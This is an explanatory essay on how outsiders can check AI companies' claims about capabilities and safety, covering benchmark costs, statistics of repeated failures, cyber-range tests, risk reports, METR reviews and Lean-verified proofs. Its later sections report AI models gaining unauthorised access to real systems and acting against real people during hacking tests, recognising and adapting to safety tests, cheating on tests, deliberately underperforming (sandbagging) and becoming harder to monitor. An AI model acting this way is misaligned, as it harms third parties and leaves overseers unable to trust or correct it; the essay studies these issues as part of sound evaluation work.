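Cost also limits outside testing. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. When it ran Humanity's Last Exam with tools on Mythos Preview, it allowed up to three million tokens per question. If all 2,500 questions used that many, a run would take 7.5 billion tokens and, at Fable 5.2's prices, cost between $60,000 (if all were input) and $300,000 (if all were output). Most questions probably need far fewer tokens, so an actual run would probably cost much less. But halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, which raises the cost again. A university group might be able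 to afford one run of a benchmark but not the repeats needed to show how much the score varies.

### How much companies disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other institutions have published an index that scores companies on 100 indicators of openness. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that 13 companies averaged 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down significantly from the year before. Stanford HAI's longer article of the same title reports that xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, among the lowest scores in the index's history. Neither shared any information about its training data or the risks of its models.

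The low average is better evidence of secrecy than the fall, which doesn't necessarily mean that each company became more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Those two scored 14 each, and without them the average for the other 11 companies would have been about 45 instead of 40, since (13 × 40 − 2 × 14)/11 ≈ 44.7.

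The index also covers more than whether outsiders can check capability claims. It includes environmental and social effects, so a company could improve its score by publishing more about these without disclosing anything new about its tests.

### Why companies keep things secret

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. Anthropic thought a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority.

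More limited access also has risks. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use answer probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, or use a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack. A tester who learns how to get past a safeguard could leak the method. People who work for several AI companies may accidentally pass know-how from one to another. Companies also need staff to supervise the access, often in the busy weeks before a release.

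Charnock and colleagues consider these problems manageable, since other industries handle similar ones with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where auditors read documents on site. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. This argument is convincing for documents and interviews but weaker for the weights of a dangerous model, because a single leak could not be undone.

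Testers lack much information that is far less sensitive than the weights. Anthropic could publish the date of each change to a classifier without helping anyone build a weapon, although a detailed description of the change might help an attacker. A thief or a competitor would gain little from knowing how many attempts were behind a benchmark score.

### What open weights settle

With an open-weight model, a tester can download the file, keep it and run it again years later. The developer can't change that copy or add a hidden safeguard to it. If two testers get different scores, they can confirm that their files are identical and look for the cause in their set-ups, as the three national institutes did with Llama. They can also read all of the model's reasoning, inspect its internals and retrain it. A developer who overstates an open-weight model's score on a public benchmark therefore risks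 being caught.

But the weights don't show what the developer trained the model on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Contamination is therefore as hard to rule out as it is for a closed model. A sceptic could search for test questions in the training data of fuller releases, such as the model from a public consortium in Switzerland that published its weights, data and training code.

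Open weights also let outsiders verify claims only about the version that the developer published. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, but outsiders could not use them to reproduce the LMArena ranking, which belonged to a different version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company and have to trust it to run the published weights.

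Tests of open models can give a rough idea of what closed ones can do. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and Epoch AI puts the average gap at about four months. Mozilla found that by September an open model was only two points behind Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index. This probably understates the gap between the underlying models, since Fable 5's score included answers from the weaker Opus 4.8 wherever the safeguards had intervened.

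## Why claims that a model is not dangerous are the hardest to check

Even testers with full access to a model struggle to show that it can't do something. A single success proves that a model can break into a network, but a failure proves only that it didn't break in on that attempt, with that prompt, those tools and that budget. A company that calls a model safe because it lacks a dangerous ability is making a claim about every set-up anyone might use, including ones nobody has tried.

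### How much fifty failures show

Repeated failures are still evidence, and a short calculation shows how strong it is. Suppose a model has the same chance p of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

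Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model fails 50 times out of 50, the limit is about 6%.

If a model fails at a dangerous task in all 50 test attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. That may be too high if people can keep trying, because a model with that rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 50 attempts. To bring the upper limit down to one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

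Real tests of dangerous abilities can involve far fewer attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had only five attempts with the full budget of 100 million tokens, and it didn't complete the attack in any of them. The rule of three is a poor approximation for so few attempts, but the exact formula puts the 95% upper limit on the model's success rate at 45%.

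Counting only successes also hides near misses. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack either, but it completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. A somewhat better model can turn near misses into successes. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Earlier failures on Cooling Tower were poor evidence of what the next version would do.

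### When the test is too weak

The rule of three accounts for chance, but not for flaws in the test. If the tester's software cuts a model off before it can finish, the model will fail all 50 attempts however able it is, and it would fail 5,000 more. The 6% limit would be correct for that software, but it wouldn't indicate what an attacker could do with better software. The limit is informative about the model's real ability only if the tester did good elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

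Poor elicitation can make a model seem much less capable than it is. On one set of hacking tasks that Meta had used, other researchers raised performance from 5% to 100% by testing more skilfully. The model was not dangerous, but Meta's low score was not evidence of that. Google DeepMind scored a model at about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then at about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

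Different testers can also get very different results from the same model. METR got Claude Sonnet 3.6 to score 0.51 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic later reported 0.21 for the same model on those tasks and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. If they are even roughly comparable, the gap between testers (0.30) was about ten times the gap between models (0.03).

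Companies have a strong reason to get the best performance they can from their models on ordinary benchmarks, because customers compare the scores. But on a test of dangerous abilities, a low score may let a company release a model sooner or with fewer safeguards. Even an honest tester can underestimate a model, because people tend to look harder for errors in results they didn't want.

Strong elicitation carries its own risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident the institute had reported in August. AISI had given AI agents internet access during a hacking test because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, so it could not use them to check anyone's claims during that time. It tightened its controls on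 internet access, added live monitoring, and was able to resume most of its testing around the end of September.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

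Anthropic's search for these cases had the same asymmetry as the tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth in transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

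The second search is much better evidence than the first, but it can't prove that no fifth incident exists. It caught all four known cases, but a search with only a 47% chance of catching each case would still have a 5% chance of catching all four, so four cases are too few to show that the search rarely misses one. Incidents that Anthropic already knew about may also have been easier to find than any others.

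### A claim of danger that held up

A claim that a model is dangerous can be much easier to confirm. OpenAI's highest rating for a model's hacking ability is "Critical". A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing the first Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level, and it increased testing of its safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch.

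AISI tested that judgement on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the network, built it with a security firm, and had the UK's National Cyber Security Centre review the design. AISI's earlier networks each contained a weakness for models to find, but this one had no deliberate way in. OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the results don't apply to the public product.

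| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The rule of three also applies when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra had no failures in 12 runs, for which the exact formula gives a failure rate of at most 22% on this network, and so a success rate of at least 78%. If all 12 runs had failed, AISI could have said with the same confidence only that the success rate in that set-up was below 22%, which would have been poor grounds for calling the model safe.

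AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) discloses that a set-up error in the test gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The result therefore doesn't show that they could have succeeded from the intended starting point. The network also had no active defenders, and a real security team might have noticed an intruder in 15 hours. But the models still had to get through the rest of a hardened network without help, and AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating.

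Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a commercial test in September, the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges in finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and none of the "Elite" ones. AISI later found that the same model compromised a hardened network in every completed run. The results are compatible because the tasks were different, but a reader who took the "Elite" result as a general limit on the model's hacking ability would have been wrongly reassured.

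### From a test result to a conclusion about safety

In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published results from tests of dangerous abilities to support their claims that their models were safe enough. Critics objected that the companies mostly left out the reasoning that connected the results to the claims. The models often did well on the tests, and the companies didn't explain why a model that did well was still safe enough, or what result would have changed their minds.

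For example, readers of OpenAI's report on o3 could not tell what kept the model below the company's threshold for biological risk. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, so o3 had not quite reached the threshold. The report gave results from four biology tests. On one, o3 was close to the highest score the test could usefully measure, and on the others it matched or substantially beat human experts.

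Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" in making such weapons. The only scores it published came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons but didn't explain how it had decided. It had earlier warned that one biology benchmark had become too easy for the results to rule out danger in Sonnet 3.7, and it did not repeat the warning in its report on the next generation of models.

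These companies could correctly reply that passing an exam does not make a model dangerous, since many people who know a lot about viruses couldn't make a weapon. But many tests measure an ability that a dangerous model would need, so they help to rule out danger only if the model fails. Once a model passes, the company needs a harder test or another argument. As models improve, companies run out of tests that their models fail.

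Newer reports answer part of the criticism. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, made an explicit argument that the risk from misaligned models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review and one by METR. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report goes further and builds its argument from eight numbered claims, which cover these points:

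- The models probably can't do much in secret.
- Expected harm from the misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- Expected harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
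- They are "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is hidden and affects everything.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
- The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

A critic can now say which step is wrong. Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may be better at acting in secret than it believes, or may notice tests more often.

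One difficulty is that the steps depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of being severely misaligned, a 20% chance of being able to act in secret, and a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. But a model that can act in secret is also more likely to get past the safeguards. If that raises the last figure to 50%, the risk is 0.5%, five times as high. Anthropic uses words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers, so readers can't do this calculation themselves.

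Other parts of the August report are less formal. In the section on AI that automates research, Anthropic kept the risk at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, finds noticeably less conviction behind that rating because models had become too capable for the company's best tests. It also notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a classifier problem that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Outsiders who had accepted the earlier rating could not have known that one of the safeguards behind it had a gap.

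Anthropic changed two of its thresholds between the February and August reports, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. It may have had good reasons, but anyone comparing the two reports has to allow for the change. Companies now explain more of their reasoning, especially about misalignment, but they still rarely say in advance what would prove them wrong. Mowshowitz made the same complaint about the bacteriophage exercise.

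### What METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's case

METR has reviewed several of these arguments with access to nonpublic material, though that access doesn't settle whether METR is independent. For its review of the report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy, and Anthropic then sent it a revised version on 3 March.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have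 disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) covered the claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. The reviewers, who describe their review as relatively lightweight, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. They could assess Anthropic's reasoning and read passages missing from the public version, but they could not establish whether the internal report described the underlying tests and records accurately.

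Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but changed none of its conclusions while the company was reviewing the text.

The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. An argument based on limited ability becomes weaker as models become more capable, so it has to be made again for each release, while one based on good safeguards might still hold for the next model.

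Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A method that would give the same reassuring result whether the risk was low or high provides little evidence that it is low. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not accept that Anthropic had shown it to be true.

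The public version of Anthropic's report leaves out some examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was accurate. The reviewers could warn readers about this but could not show them the examples.

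METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any important finding depended on the redacted information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

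METR agreed with Anthropic, but the more useful part of its finding is that a company can be right that the present risk is low and still miss the point at which its own policy calls for more caution.

### Claims that nobody yet knows how to verify

Better access would not fully solve the problem if nobody knows how to measure the risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody currently knows how to measure the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

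No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model behave better or only taught it to do well on the tests. Even a sound measurement might soon be out of date, because nobody knows how suddenly AI will improve once it does much of the work of building its successors. Cotra considers companies' claims on these matters too broad and imprecise to verify or disprove, and says no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

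Cotra concludes that outside groups should focus less on verifying claims and more on producing evidence. They should form hypotheses about the risk, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Rival companies could then learn from each other's safety work, which they rarely discuss with each other in private. Scientists elsewhere could reach their own conclusions and judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

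This is a demanding standard, and Cotra admits that METR doesn't fully meet it. For its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR published a detailed account of its methods but not its prompts or code. Readers still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they don't have to rely as much on its judgement.

Governments and companies may have to make decisions before the science is ready. Cotra allows for this by asking companies to keep managing their own safety and slow down when necessary. But Cotra's argument is a reason not to treat an outsider's approval as proof of safety. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its policy, but that is little evidence about the risk if nobody knows whether the policy works.

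### Models that recognise or cheat on tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It matters most for claims about how a model will behave, because a model that recognises a test can change its behaviour until the test is over. Recognising a maths test, by contrast, does not help a model solve the problems.

AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

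Suppose a model behaved well in all 100 runs of a test but mentioned in 96 of them that it might be in a test. If all 100 runs count, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour at about 3%. Counting only the four runs in which it showed no suspicion raises the limit to 53%. That is probably too strict, because a model can suspect it is in a test without acting any differently. But the model may have suspected a test in those four runs too, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes knew it was being tested without writing this down.

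Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been told that the systems around it were simulated when some were real. A model that behaves recklessly when it believes its environment is simulated can do real damage if the environment is real.

One response is to make tests more realistic, since inconsistent details can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Another is to watch models while they do real work. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour. This is less artificial than a test, but the records belong to the company, so outsiders can't check its findings without its help.

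Monitoring is also getting harder. A monitor, often another AI model, reads a model's actions and written reasoning to catch it doing something undesirable. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. This directly affects safety claims, because two of the eight steps in Anthropic's argument depend on safeguards, including monitoring, to prevent harm.

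A model cheats on a test when it gets a good score without doing what the test was meant to measure. METR reported in June 2025 that several leading models, including o3, sometimes did this. Testers who count a cheating run as a success overstate the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 45 of 50 runs and fails the other five without cheating. Counting all 50 runs as failures gives an upper limit of 6% on the model's success rate, but counting only the five runs without cheating gives an upper limit of 45%.

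In hacking tests, cheating can be hard to distinguish from skill. A route into the network that the testers didn't plan may be what a real attacker would look for, or it may exist only because of a mistake in the test. Somebody has to read the records of the run to find out which.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In Apollo Research's 2024 tests, some models deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove that ability. Testers can therefore no longer assume that a model that fails was trying to succeed, although the experiment was artificial and doesn't show that models hide dangerous abilities in practice.

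### Test material that nobody can publish

Some test material is too dangerous to release. A good exam on making a biological weapon could also serve as a study guide, and a full record of a successful attack on a network could help someone repeat it. Publication would also risk contamination, in which models are trained on the test material.

But secrecy makes ordinary mistakes harder to find. The three institutes that tested Llama on school maths shared code and answers, which let them find the error that had lowered one score. A similar error in a secret biology test would make a model look less dangerous than it is. Outsiders would see only the low score that the company had hoped for.

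Companies could still publish much more than they do without revealing the questions. They could give the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scores of human experts, and state before the test what result would change their decision. The critics in 2025 mostly wanted information of this kind. AISI disclosed the set-up error in its own network test, an error few outsiders could have discovered. Readers can take it into account without knowing how the models got in.

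Reviewers with permission to see the hazardous material can check the rest if they also know the subject. A virologist could judge whether the questions cover the hard parts of making a weapon, and a testing specialist could judge whether the model had a fair chance to answer them. The public would still have to take their word on both.

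## Results that can be checked without access to the model

The public has to trust reviewers' reports about secret test material, but it can check some AI results directly. If a company announces that its model has factored 8,633 and publishes the factors 89 and 97, anyone can multiply them to check the answer, even if the model has been deleted.

Even results on very hard problems can be checked without access to the model if its output contains the evidence for the claim. Mathematical proofs come closest to meeting this condition. Software maintainers usually have to confirm a reported flaw, and confirming a biological discovery requires laboratory work.

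### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians often leave out steps they expect readers to fill in, so a mistake in one of those steps can go unnoticed. No researcher can personally check every result, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck".

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that the writer, whether a person or an AI model, has to spell out every step, however trivial.

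For example, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even could be stated in Lean as the claim that for any whole numbers a and b there is a whole number c with 2a + 2b = 2c. The proof has to supply c, which is a + b, and then derive 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) from the distributive law. That law is in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean that experts have checked. If the writer had put a − b by mistake, the last step would not follow, and Lean would reject the proof.

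A small part of Lean called the kernel does the final check, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof or most of Lean's own code. But the kernel can have flaws too, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to interpreting claims of Lean-checked proofs, mentions a recent bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that users can export a proof and check it independently. If they use a second checker, a false proof would have to get past both programs.

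Lean code can also contain shortcuts, which noze describes in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The word "sorry" marks a gap in a proof, and Lean lets the writer build on the unproved step. Another command hands part of the checking to the compiler, so users have to trust a larger body of code. Both are easy to search for, and noze found neither in the main files of the ten-result release it examined.

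The length of a Lean proof matters little, because a powerful enough computer can check it without anyone reading every line. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the Lean code for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models in November 2026, runs to 17.4 million lines. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's machine ran out of memory. The code compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent Buzzard.

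### Why a person still has to read the statement

The proof assistant Lean checks that a statement written in code follows from the axioms, but someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the theorem the company says it has proved.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempt to prove it.

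A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If the writer accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true because no number could meet both conditions. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's problem.

A specialist can often rule out such mistakes quickly. In October OpenAI published a proof that narrowed down where the Riemann zeta function can be zero. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) see little room for rigging in the proof's Lean statement, which is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function.

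Other statements need definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 extra lines just to state it. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

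The best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom proved it. If a definition had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would have been false and Lean would have rejected the proof. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, because a list with extra entries could still include every group.

### Two theorems from November 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The theorem is about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas take to compute. For a grid of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The theorem implies that the permanent has no comparably fast method, because the number of operations for an n × n grid grows faster than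 any fixed power of n.

Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two companies' results. Anthropic proved that the number of operations is at least

exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c, and OpenAI proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. To compare this with a fixed power, write nᵏ as exp(k log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) is log n multiplied by (log n)^(1/3), and the second factor keeps growing, Anthropic's exponent eventually overtakes k log n whatever k is. The best known method needs about 2ⁿ operations, so the true number could be far higher than either bound.

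An internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP. Outsiders can't use that model, but they don't need it to confirm the theorem. The proof's Lean code has roughly 73,000 lines, and Lean checked the argument before any mathematician had read all of it. Aaronson considers this a much higher standard than journals normally demand. OpenAI's proof appeared about four hours after Anthropic's, also with Lean code. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

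The startup Physical Superintelligence used its own research software and an internal Claude model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture concerns a polynomial of degree d whose inputs are each 0 or 1 and whose output lies between 0 and 1. If the output varies by a reasonable amount, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. The proof shows that this influence is at least roughly 1/d⁶, however many inputs there are.

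*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) explains why the conjecture matters for quantum computing. A polynomial of degree at most 2T can describe the behaviour of a quantum algorithm that reads its input T times. An ordinary computer can read the most influential part of the input, simplify the polynomial, and repeat until the unread parts hardly affect the result. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

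This proof has a Lean certificate, and experts have also worked through and understood it. Four of them, at MIT and Stanford, have written their own explanation. A theorem can still be misreported. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, told 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead", but the theorem rules out only one type of quantum advantage, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist.

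People may also know that a theorem is true long before they understand why. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem concerning which tasks are hard to solve even approximately. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

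### The 722 manuscripts

A claim about an AI achievement usually covers both the result and how the developer got it, including the prompts, any help from people, the cost, and the failed attempts.

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September 2026, announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. That number was hard to test until 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The model was still unreleased, but mathematicians could now look for mistakes in the manuscripts.

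About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but that doesn't guarantee that Lean has checked the main result. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI published the code it had and never claimed that it proved more.

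OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. Code that covered the faulty step would have exposed the error.

Fourteen other proofs needed repairs by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Together with the withdrawals, this makes 17 problems among 722 papers, about 2.4%. Few people had read the papers by then, so the true rate is probably higher for those without Lean code. Some papers also depend on others in the release, so one error can affect several results.

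Outsiders could formalise the rest of OpenAI's proofs themselves. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes a mathematician's use of AI to verify research papers in Lean and links to instructions for anyone with a subscription to a frontier model. A sceptic could use a rival company's model to check one of OpenAI's proofs.

How a proof was produced is harder to check than whether it is correct, even when the proof comes with Lean code. OpenAI said that most of its results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). But it published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten proofs. For the others, readers can't tell whether someone rewrote the question several times or suggested a promising approach.

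Even a published account of the reasoning may not help much. Henry Yuen had partly solved one of the problems that OpenAI's AI later finished. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes from the Lean code that the proof is correct, but calls OpenAI's reasoning document "interesting but opaque".

The cost is also OpenAI's own estimate. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. This estimate appears to leave out failed attempts. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or one in 10.8. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each problem with a published result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap for research mathematics, but it is more than ten times what the announcement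 suggests.

### Software flaws

When an AI model finds a flaw in a program, the program's maintainers can often reproduce it without the model. If they fix it, the public has good evidence that the flaw was real. Until then, the finder has good reason to keep the details private, because an attacker could use them. The public therefore has to wait for confirmation, whereas anyone with Lean can check a formal proof immediately.

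Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports on a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

The fixed flaws make up 4.3% of the total. This is a serious objection to any claim that the programme has already made software much safer, but weak evidence about whether the findings are real. An unfixed flaw may be genuine and waiting for a busy maintainer, or it may be a duplicate, trivial or a false alarm. Based on the fixed and total counts alone, the share of genuine flaws could be anywhere between about 4% and 100%.

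A sample could narrow that range. An independent reviewer could pick 100 of the unfixed reports at random and ask the maintainers whether each flaw was real. The share they confirmed would probably be within 10 percentage points of the true share. The maintainers could answer without revealing how to exploit the flaws, but they would have to spend time investigating each report.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

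In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Another researcher with the sequences could confirm that they are in the databases and resemble CRISPR. Finding out what the enzymes do takes experiments, and their function was still unknown in early October.

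CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

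Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

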